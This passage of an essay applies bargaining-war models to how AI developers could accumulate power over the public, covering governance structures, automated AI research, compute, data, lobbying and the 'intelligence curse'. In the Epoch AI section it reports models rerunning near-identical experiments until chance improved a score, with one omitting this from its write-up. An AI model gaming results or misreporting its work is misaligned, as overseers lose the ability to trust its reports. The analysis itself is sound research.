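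The public can lose everything even if b is below 1. With these values of δ and c, the resting point reaches 1 when b is 0.8. When b is between 0.8 and 1, the steps shrink, but not fast enough to keep the public from losing everything. A less harmful break would help the public a great deal. If c were 0.1 instead of 1, the path with b = 0.5 would settle at 0.52, and b would have to reach 0.98 before the public lost everything.

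### Why the public keeps agreeing

In the first round of the b = 1.5 case, a break is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the public. Accepting is also worth 4, because the public keeps 0.493 this round and a break next round would be worth 3.897, which counts for 3.507 today. The public therefore gains nothing by refusing, and the same is true in every later round until it surrenders. The public makes no mistake at any point, and the developer does not deceive it.

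The value of 4 does not depend on b, so at the start the public is indifferent between a path that leaves it with 0.3 forever and one that leaves it with nothing from round 26. This results from discounting, since when δ is 0.9 the public gives round 26 only about 7% of the weight of round 1.

A more patient public would lose its share more slowly. When b is 1, the developer gains c(1−δ)² per round. If δ is 0.99 and c is still 1, the gain is 0.0001 per round, and the public would take 5,000 rounds to lose its half. If δ is 0.8, it would take 13 rounds. The people who agree to a concession may be less patient than those who will live with it. For example, a councillor who faces an election in two years has less reason than a young resident to worry about the town's position in twenty years.

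In this model, a developer that turned its gains into strength faster would not win much faster, because the public would foresee the faster exploitation and concede less each time. If rounds were half as long, c would double relative to the value of a round and δ would rise to about 0.95. The developer would then gain about 0.005 in each shorter round when b is 1, so its share would grow at almost the same speed in calendar time.

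The starting share can decide which side loses. When b is 1.5, the resting point is 0.3, and the share moves away from it on both sides. A developer that starts with 0.31 eventually takes everything, although this takes more than 110 rounds. If it starts with 0.29, the public would rather break off relations than let it keep that much, so it has to make repeated concessions until it is left with 0.1. If the public lost only 0.1 from a break, this tipping point would be 0.48, so almost any lead would decide the outcome. When b is 0.5, an early lead does not last, and even a developer that started with 0.9 would lose share until it reached 0.7.

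The tipping point is below one half because the developer makes take-it-or-leave-it demands. When b is exactly 1, which side gains depends entirely on who makes the demands. If the public made them instead, and a break set the developer back by 1, the developer would lose 0.01 a round. Fearon showed that the rules of bargaining matter much less when strength responds clearly more or less than in proportion to the share. He assumed that either side can always break off relations and that the share never reverses direction. Under those assumptions, if attack is easy and the start is unequal enough, the weaker side loses all or nearly all of its share under any bargaining rules. If defence is easy, the shares end up in a middle range unless the start is extreme.

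### Promises and sudden jumps

In these examples, relations never break down because the developer can always find a demand small enough for the public to accept, a practice known as salami tactics. The developer can't do this if a small gain brings a sudden jump in strength. Fearon's examples are a river crossing and high ground such as the Golan Heights, where a few kilometres can decide a war.

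Suppose the developer holds a share of 0.5 and would win a break with probability 0.65. A break reduces each side's payoff by 1. Any share above 0.5 would immediately raise the developer's probability of winning to 0.95. For AI, the extra share might be permission to run a critical national system.

The developer can expect 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 from a break, which is more than the 5 it would get by keeping half forever. The public can expect 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 from a break. If the public concedes even a small amount, it keeps about 0.5 this round and then faces a developer that can take everything, so it refuses and relations break down.

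Both sides would do better with a permanent division of 0.6 and 0.4, which would be worth 6 to the developer and 4 to the public. They cannot reach it because the public knows that a developer with 0.6 would demand the rest. This is a commitment problem, because a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. The developer loses from it too, since it gets 5.5 instead of 6.

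Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* finds the same mechanism in three kinds of war. States may attack a rising rival before it grows too strong, strike first because doing so brings an advantage, or fight over something that affects later bargaining. In each case, a large, rapid shift in power can cause bargaining to break down. The shift can come from a rival's faster economic growth as well as from a concession, so a public that conceded nothing could still face this problem if a developer's capabilities suddenly improved.

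Breakdowns can also happen when the parties cannot divide the issue finely enough. In the b = 1.5 case, the public would accept a first demand of 0.007 but refuse one of 0.02. If 0.02 were the smallest possible demand, the developer would have to choose between a break and the existing division. At an even split it would prefer the existing division, but with a larger share it might prefer a break. Fearon concluded that when concessions can be made only in discrete steps and both sides care enough about the future, moderate imbalances of power lead to war, while rough equality and extreme inequality are both peaceful.

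This suggests one defence for the public, which is to insist on deciding related permissions as a package so that a developer cannot obtain each one separately. It works only if the public can hold to that rule when a developer offers a harmless-looking exception. The defence also becomes riskier as the developer gets stronger.

Better information does not always prevent a conflict of this kind. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939. As the government learned more about Hitler's aims, it became more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. Separately, Powell says a state may fight because deterring a threat forever may cost more than trying to remove it. By analogy, a government that had to supervise a powerful developer indefinitely might come to prefer a ban, even if supervision was working.

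### What the model leaves out

Fearon's proof does not show that the world satisfies his assumptions. His main empirical implication is very broad. It is that periods when attack is easy should leave fewer, larger states. He noted that this fits some histories of Europe, but it does not provide an estimate of b for AI, which depends on how far money, data and influence turn into later leverage.

Fearon acknowledged that a world of more than two states may bring more complicated coalitions. Leaving these out is a serious omission when the model is applied to AI. The public can buy from rival developers, and a developer that demands too much may lose customers to one that asks for less. Rivals can also weaken the public's position by lobbying a government together for a concession they all want. The public cannot decide as a single actor to break off relations, and one subscriber who leaves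 bears all the disadvantages of leaving while barely affecting the developer.

The model also holds the total fixed, whereas AI could make it much larger. If the total grew by 5% a round while the shares followed the b = 1.5 path, the public would have only 23% of the total by round 25, but that would be worth 0.79, compared with 0.5 at the start. In the next round the public would lose everything, so rising living standards would not show that its bargaining position was secure. But if the developer's share settled at 0.7, the public could have a smaller share than before and still be much better off.

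In the model, both sides know all the quantities, but in reality nobody knows b. If b is really 1.5 but the public thinks it is 0.5, the public will accept a first demand of 0.018 and end up with a position worth 3.84 instead of 4. A developer that understands better than outsiders how quickly it can use its gains could profit from this mistake. The opposite mistake can cause a break that neither side wants. If the developer thinks b is 0.5 and demands 0.018, a public that thinks b is 1.5 will refuse.

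The game also ends with a single winner, a much more drastic outcome than most disputes with a company have. But Fearon also considered a version in which a fight only changes the division and bargaining then continues, and reported very similar results.

The largest difference from bargaining between states is law. No court can hold a state to a promise about its future demands, but a customer can enforce a contract against a developer, and a legislature can limit what developers may demand. Law can solve the commitment problem as long as the developer cannot change the law. But if the dispute includes influence over legislators and regulators, the developer's gains can weaken the institutions that would enforce its promises.

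### Whether a developer can bind itself

The model can show how strong a binding promise would have to be. Suppose a developer promises to keep its share at x for ever. If it later breaks the promise and starts making demands again, it can push the public down to the value of a break and keep everything else. Its gain from doing so is:

(p(x) − x) / (1−δ) + c

At a share of 0.5, this gain is 1 in all three cases. At 0.7, it is zero when b is 0.5, still 1 when b is 1, and 2 when b is 1.5. When advantages compound, a fixed penalty that works early can therefore become too weak later. If b is 1.5, for example, a penalty worth 1.5 would be enough to hold the developer at 0.5 but would fail once its share passed 0.6.

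Anthropic has tried to limit itself through an unusually detailed ownership structure. Founders of many technology companies keep most of the votes when they sell shares to the public, but Anthropic's founders share control of the board with the company's trust. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders' company and ordinary shareholders elect the other three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei.

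The seven founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this does not reduce their control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that their special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote, has no economic rights and that new stock cannot dilute it. A founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how to cast that vote. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders together own about a tenth of the company, so if they kept their pledges and sold nothing, they would own about 2% and still control the majority of the vote.

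The pledge does give the founders less to gain personally from a higher price or a more generous licence, because they will give away most of the proceeds. But founders may want power for other reasons, including a sincere belief that they would use it well. A binding promise would have to limit what they can demand, which the pledge doesn't do.

The founders' control has some limits. They direct the share by majority vote, so Dario Amodei cannot use it alone. If they cannot form a majority, the share follows the split among ordinary shareholders. According to Ya Libnan, a founder can lose their place in the group by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The special vote ends once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. But successors can take founders' places, so the arrangement could outlast the people whose character is now a reason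 to support it.

The trust could be a stronger constraint, because its right to elect directors has no expiry date. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees receive a separate class of stock that carries votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than one focused on AI safety.

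The trust gives the public only a weak reason to make concessions, because outsiders have had difficulty checking how firmly it can act. In October 2026, before the share sale, loops pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that neither the trust's founding agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. The company's certificate of incorporation gave shareholders no way to override the trust, so loops inferred that any power to override it must be in the unpublished agreement.

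An earlier version of the structure let a large majority of investors dissolve the trust. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports a study of such arrangements by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. Fried considered this "kill switch" an advantage because it would stop the trustees from going too far. It would protect investors if the trust were reckless, but it is a weakness for a public that wants a lasting limit on the company's demands, since the people who would profit from removing the limit could do so.

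Fried and Reiter found only two earlier companies with guardians who could override investors in this way, and both cases went badly. At the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, independent directors decided in 2021 to stop an Israeli licensee from selling its products. The parent company, Unilever, overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. At OpenAI, the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company depended on staff who could leave. Two failures are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a formal right to stop a company is of little use if the guardians cannot bear the consequences of using it.

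Competition makes it harder for a developer to bind itself alone. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow AI development on its own, because it thinks any further measures have to apply across the industry. The company also expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed in using AI to improve AI. If it is right, a developer that promised restraint might only lose its position to one that had promised nothing. A law that applied to every developer would avoid this, at least where the state could enforce it.

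A developer can also give up some of what makes it strong, as a state does when it scraps a weapons programme. Releasing a model's weights does this permanently for that model, and a long fixed-price contract does it until the contract expires. Anthropic's founders have not given up anything comparable. They have promised to give away most of their wealth and accepted a board they do not fully choose, but they have kept the controlling vote.

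## What could keep the developers' advantage growing

In Fearon's model, b is how much today's share adds to tomorrow's strength. Nobody has measured it. For AI, b would be high if each gain gave a developer something that made the next gain easier and that nobody else could get. That something could be AI systems that speed up AI research, revenue that buys computing power, data that customers supply by using a model, or influence over the laws that bind developers.

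### Automated AI research

A developer can use its best model to help build the next one. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) argues that this could turn a small lead into an enormous one. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years, but a few months would contain much more progress if AI greatly sped up research. The table shows how far ahead a developer with a three-month lead would be if capability were a single quantity that doubled at regular intervals.

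| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

The follower in the last row is still only three months behind. The gap grows even though the follower improves as quickly as the leader did three months earlier.

Cotra thinks this could happen around "AI research parity", which *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines as the point when removing the AI systems would slow research more than removing the people. A company slightly ahead at that point might soon have AI that no institution and no rival's AI could defend against. Software developers already rely on AI to find flaws before attackers with AI do, and auditors, police forces and armies may come to rely on it too. If Claude were the only AI good enough to protect people from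 Claude, everyone would have to buy that protection from Anthropic, the company that posed the threat. A government would have almost no outside option, because refusing would leave it defenceless. The leading company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

Cotra objects to the remedy of keeping several companies level because a tight race leaves less time for safety work. She instead proposes requiring developers to offer for sale any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would check compliance with both rules.

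The first rule would counter the loop directly, because rivals and governments could use the same AI as the leader. It would need enough detail to stop a developer from charging a price that nobody would pay or, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, selling the model with limits on AI research. The rule would also conflict with safety precautions. If Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally in April, the rule would have required it to sell the model to attackers as well as defenders.

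A reader called Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what values AI models have and when companies release them. The US government's June order cutting off access to Anthropic's best models makes this easier to imagine. Nationalisation would shift the advantage to the government without stopping it from growing, and Linch acknowledged that it would bring its own risks of concentrated power.

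The argument depends on how much AI research AI can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the estimated length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

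This does not mean that a model can replace an employee for three days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks in its earlier measurements had clear goals and answers that software could check, and that the people it timed had no background in the project, much like new contractors. The times recorded for these people are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time, which matters more for this loop, changed by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

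Models did worse on work that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful.

In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could complete a whole research project. They asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

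Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Sol did not mention this in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still failed to match it fully, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

These results are compatible with METR's, because a model can be excellent at long programming tasks and still be poor at choosing an idea, testing it honestly and deciding when to give up. But Epoch AI's test used only one human invention, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

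Figures from inside the companies also suggest that METR's horizons overstate what AI can do in everyday research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Succeeding about half the time on three-hour tasks implies a horizon of about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's 27. The gap is larger when the work has to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that for 80% success, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Anthropic has published less, and could be ahead of both.

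AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do all of it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is the best evidence of this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be working:

1. A model's capability depends on computing power and on the methods used to train it. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
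2. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the output with the same computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, so they need more and more help from AI just to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is that they now work as if they were 10 times faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

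The loop could stop at the second or third step. Labour becomes less useful when there is too little computing power to test ideas, and each discovery takes more work than the last. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no sign of either obstacle preventing further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. If each gain leads to a proportionally smaller one, such as 10, then 8, then 6.4, the total levels off at 50. If each leads to a proportionally larger one, such as 10, then 12, then 14.4, the gains keep growing. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, but that a shortage of computing power could still weaken the second. He expects AI to automate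 research sooner than he did before, but considers runaway progress after that far from inevitable.

Others are more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but that people still set its research priorities. Ho and Whitfill warn that the whole debate rests on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommend experiments to improve them.

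Automated research already makes later gains easier, but whether it favours one developer over the rest is less clear. If Anthropic alone had been progressing twice as fast for a year, its public models should have pulled well ahead, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still trading first place in November. Either Anthropic's rivals have sped up too, or Anthropic keeps its largest improvements in-house. If progress continues to accelerate, automated research is the loop most likely to push b above 1, because a rival could match the leader's pace and still fall further behind.

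### Money and computing power

A shortage of computing power for experiments would favour the developers that can buy the most of it. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and those chips help produce a still better model.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Some of this money goes on serving customers, but a newcomer would now need tens of billions of dollars to compete with either company. Even large companies can struggle to get enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

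Revenue does not yet pay for all this, so for now the loop depends on investors, who can refuse to supply more money. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI took in almost three times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. By the end of November its annualised revenue was about $50 billion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) relays a report that that figure had hardly changed in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

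Anthropic's flotation on 19 November showed how much money investors were willing to supply. It raised about $81 billion, the most on record, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after a day's trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The $81 billion would cover about two years of Anthropic's computing at the third quarter's rate, or about one year if spending kept growing fourfold annually.

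Investors had become much more nervous about AI by then. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the flotation, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it.

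Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an AI crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals, as happened with the railways, unless regulators act first. If a small developer runs out of money, a company with plenty of cash can buy its data centres cheaply and hire its staff. Customers then have fewer alternatives, even though the surviving company's model is no better than before. Anthropic raised a record sum two weeks after a sharp fall in the market, which fits this argument but is only one case.

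But the largest AI developers may not be the companies with cash to spare in a crash. Anthropic would have less revenue to meet its largely fixed computing commitments, while Google, which earns large profits from other businesses, could wait longer for a recovery. Wheeler's argument is therefore more convincing for the biggest technology companies than for specialised AI developers. A new competitor could also benefit from a crash by buying a bankrupt company's data centre at a low price.

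A more extreme possibility is that one actor outgrows the rest of the world without attacking anyone. In 2025, Tom Davidson argued that a country could do this. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can build more AI and robots, a larger economy might grow faster, and an early leader's share of the world's output would keep rising.

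OpenAI's annualised revenue is less than 0.05% of world output. If it tripled every year while the rest of the world grew by 5%, it would equal the rest of the world's output in a little over seven years. No company has come close to sustaining that growth, and revenue growth normally slows once a company has reached most of its customers. To keep growing, a developer would need factories, power stations, land and chips, whose owners could ask for a share of the gains. A state could also tax the developer or stop it from building. The leading developer could outgrow the rest of the world only if it could do without other people's resources before they could copy its technology. This is more plausible for a country than for a company inside one.

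Money clearly makes it easier for the leading developers to extend their lead over small rivals, few of which can afford to compete. The evidence that money lets one leading developer get far ahead of the others is much weaker. Several of them can raise tens of billions of dollars, and a company that depends on investors and has huge fixed costs can lose its advantage quickly.

### Data from use

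Search engines improve by tracking which results people click on. AI developers could benefit in the same way, because users correct a model's mistakes, choose between its answers and show it how they do their jobs. A more popular model would get more of this data, improve faster and become more popular still.

This loop does not appear to be strong. OpenAI has had many more consumer users than Anthropic for years, yet the two companies' best models get similar scores.

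Each extra piece of data adds less than the last. With 10,000 ratings, a developer can measure how many users prefer one style of answer to another to within about one percentage point. With a million ratings, a hundred times as many, it can measure this to within a tenth of a point, but the extra precision would rarely change its decision.

Developers can also create much of the training data they need. A model that writes a program can run it to see whether it works, and a model that solves a mathematical problem can check the proof, without involving a customer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. Rivals can also train their own models on a popular model's answers.

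Usage data probably matters more for rare and complicated work. If a particular kind of insurance claim appears in one request in a million, a developer with a billion requests has seen about a thousand examples, while one with ten million has seen about ten. No simple program can check whether the model handled the claim well, so an experienced claims handler's corrections would be valuable. Agents that work inside companies for months could collect many such corrections. But business customers can forbid the developer to train on these corrections, and the largest customers are the most able to insist on this.

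On this evidence, usage data helps developers that already have customers, but with diminishing returns. It gives them a lasting advantage more in specialised work than in their models' general ability.

### Political influence

Influence over the law could free a developer from promises that the law would otherwise enforce. A developer that won lighter rules or lower taxes would also keep more revenue, and it could spend some of that money on influencing the law again.

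AI developers and their investors have begun spending more on politics. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on US federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

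These sums are large for politics but small for the AI industry. Leading the Future's first $100 million was about an eighth of 1% of what investors paid for Anthropic's shares in November. AI companies could therefore spend many times more on politics without buying fewer chips.

However, spending more might not get developers much more. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed research on campaign contributions and found little evidence that contributions changed how legislators voted. If contributions reliably bought valuable laws, companies would give far more than they do. The paper predates today's very large independent political groups, which can influence a legislator just by threatening to support an opponent. Developers also disagree with one another, as the two groups above show, though probably less about taxes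 on AI or permits for data centres.

A government's dependence on AI may give developers more influence than donations do. A minister whose department could not work without a company's models would have to take the company's objections seriously. If AI replaced many workers, the government might also rely more on taxes from developers, and workers might have less leverage. But dependence has not stopped governments from acting against developers, as Anthropic's two clashes with the US government this year showed.

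Developers can also influence the rules through voluntary commitments. The commitment signed at the White House in September 2026 can help the public if it sets a clear standard that journalists can check and legislators can later make compulsory. But it can also delay legislation by making a law seem unnecessary. Delay would do little harm if developers' advantages were stable, but more if they are compounding, because developers would then be increasingly tempted to break their promises.

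The evidence does not yet show that political gains are making further gains easier. Political gains could still be harder to reverse than gains in revenue or data. A customer can leave a bad supplier when a better one appears, but the public may need to win several elections to repeal a bad law.

### Why cheaper models do not close the gap

Rivals' ability to catch up works against most of these loops. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and about $6 in two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Ordinary users benefit as well as companies. According to Epoch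 AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that ran on a home computer's graphics card that year were no more than a year behind the frontier.

Under these conditions, a developer cannot profit from an old model for long. It has to keep spending to stay ahead, and if it stops for a year, an equivalent product may be available for almost nothing. Falling costs do less to reduce political influence, because laws that favor developers stay in force even when models become cheap.

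They also strengthen customers' bargaining positions less than the figures suggest. The table uses the earlier contract, which cost the developer 20 to fulfil. It shows what happens under an even split if the firm's other tool improves, first alone and then together with the developer's model.

| Situation | Value of the best model | Gain from the other tool | Price | Firm's gain | What the firm loses if there is no deal |
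|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Only the other tool improves | 100 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Both improve | 200 | 60 | 80 | 120 | 60 |

In the last row, the firm is twice as well off as it is today, and its alternative is better than it has ever been. But the firm also depends on the developer three times as much, because the best model has improved more than the alternative.

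Whether the best model is worth that much more depends on the work. If a model already translates invoices without mistakes, a better one adds nothing. Customers who need AI for such tasks gain bargaining power every year. In other work, success depends on which models opponents have. A fall in the price of last year's best model doesn't make a bank's systems any safer if attackers are using this year's. The same applies to litigation, trading and, above all, the race to build better AI.

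A lower price can sometimes make up for lower ability. If an old model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, a firm that can buy 13 attempts for what one used to cost has about a 49% chance of getting at least one right answer, assuming the attempts are independent. But the firm has to be able to recognise the right answer. It can test 13 computer programs, whereas it may not be able to tell which of 13 conflicting business strategies is right. Extra attempts also don't help with a problem the old model can never solve.

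Falling costs also help the leader, which can run more copies of its best model on research for the same money. If open models remain a year behind, faster progress widens the gap in capability. They would be half as capable as the leader's model if capability doubles every 12 months, but only one-sixteenth as capable if it doubles every three months. Rivals could shorten the delay by studying the leader's products and training on their answers, but only if the leader sells access to its best model.

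## What the public can withhold, and whether it will last

A developer with the best model still needs people to build it, customers to pay for it, data to train it on, land and electricity to run it, and a government that lets it operate. Other people control these things and can refuse to supply them. How much leverage this gives them depends on what the developer would lose. The public therefore loses leverage when AI progress gives developers a substitute for something the public supplies, and gains leverage when AI progress makes developers need more of it.

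### Labour

Developers depend most directly on their own staff. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2023 OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. Few people can train a frontier model, so companies have to take such threats seriously, but the threats would matter much less if AI systems could do the research.

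Workers elsewhere can put pressure on employers and governments. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. Strikes work because they cost employers money, and AI can reduce that cost long before it replaces anyone. Suppose AI could handle enough claims during a strike to recover 70% of what an insurer would otherwise lose. The insurer might still employ all its claims staff at the same wage, but they would have lost most of their leverage.

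Automation can also strengthen the bargaining position of the workers who remain, because a small group can halt a whole operation if nobody else can do its part of the work. Containers and cranes replaced most dockworkers decades ago, but in October 2024 about 45,000 of those who were left closed ports along the US East and Gulf coasts for three days and won a pay rise of about 62% over six years.

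### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could remove the reasons that governments and companies have for looking after people at all. They compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of some states that live on oil revenue to neglect their citizens. In an earlier version of the argument, Drago likened advanced AI to coal and oil because only very wealthy actors could develop it and a few would control it. The argument has five steps:

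1. Governments and companies get most of their income from people's work and spending, so they benefit when people are healthy and educated.
2. AI comes to do most of this work more cheaply.
3. Income then comes mainly from AI and the things it needs, such as chips, robots and electricity.
4. Spending on people brings in little extra income, so governments and companies have less reason to do it.
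5. People cannot force them to spend more by striking or withholding taxes, because nobody needs their work or their money.

Nobody has to seize power for this to happen, which makes it a form of what researchers call gradual disempowerment.

Research on oil states supports the argument only in part. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil were less democratic. One of his explanations was that people who pay little tax demand less from their government. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not become less democratic as they relied more on resources. Some oil-rich autocracies may have been autocratic before they found oil.

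Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over revenue that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, it matters who collects the money. Companies now collect most AI revenue. A government that taxed developers heavily could use the money to support people who had lost their jobs, but if those taxes replaced the ones its citizens paid, it would also come to resemble an oil state.

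The curse also has clear exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has taxed the oil companies heavily and saved much of the proceeds in a public fund. Botswana, which depends on diamonds, has held regular elections since independence, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) found that resources slowed economic growth only where institutions were weak. On this evidence, a country with strong courts and real elections has a good chance of avoiding the fourth step.

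These exceptions are less reassuring about the fifth step. Oil never replaced Norway's teachers, nurses and engineers, who still pay taxes and can still strike. Kuwait and Qatar may be a closer comparison. Foreigners do most of the work there, and citizens receive generous benefits but have far less power than Norwegians to insist that the benefits continue. People could live well in an economy that did not depend on their work and still have a weak bargaining position.

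The second and third steps have barely begun. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The shortfall equals about 1% of American employment, and the report names AI only as a possible cause. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Taxes on personal incomes and payrolls still supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, while OpenAI's annualised revenue equals about 1% of federal revenue.

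Workers can lose leverage without it showing in job numbers, as happened with the insurer's claims staff. The report also attributes the shortfall to companies not hiring people, and people without jobs cannot go on strike.

### Customers

Customers provide nearly all of a developer's income, and their complaints can get quick results when rivals sell something similar. Anthropic, for example, partly backed down after complaints about Claude Fable 5's hidden limits. But consumers have less influence over a company that earns most of its money from businesses, and a business that has built its work around one model may be unable to switch.

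AI progress could further weaken customers' bargaining power if developers found it more profitable to use their best models themselves than to sell access to them. A company that used a private model to design drugs would still need someone to buy the drugs, but it would no longer need to please people who wanted to use the model. Today's developers are far from this because they depend on revenue from subscriptions and business contracts.

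### Data

Writers, researchers, hospitals and ordinary users control information that developers want. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* explains why they get so little for it. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero even if it was expensive to produce. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of finding useful ideas in large amounts of text have kept the price higher. AI removes much of that difficulty, since a model can draw on millions of documents and reuse ideas that copyright does not protect. Most of the gain then goes to whoever has the computing power and money to exploit the information.

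The paper proposes that organisations representing many producers negotiate over what developers may do with the information, what they must report and how much they pay. This would need several changes:

- Governments would have to confirm that such organisations do not break competition law, which often forbids sellers to agree on prices.
- Researchers would need better ways to measure how much a set of data improves a model.
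- Producers would have to stop developers from collecting the same information without permission.

Data holders could get more for their data by bargaining jointly. Suppose the records of a hundred hospitals would add 100 to the value of a medical model, and the records of any 99 would add 99.9. A hospital that bargains alone can withhold only 0.1. If it splits that evenly with the developer, it gets 0.05, and the hundred hospitals together get 5. If they bargain as one body, they can withhold the whole 100, and the same even split gives them 50. Hospitals would then be tempted to leave and sell their records separately, so the body would need some way to keep its members.

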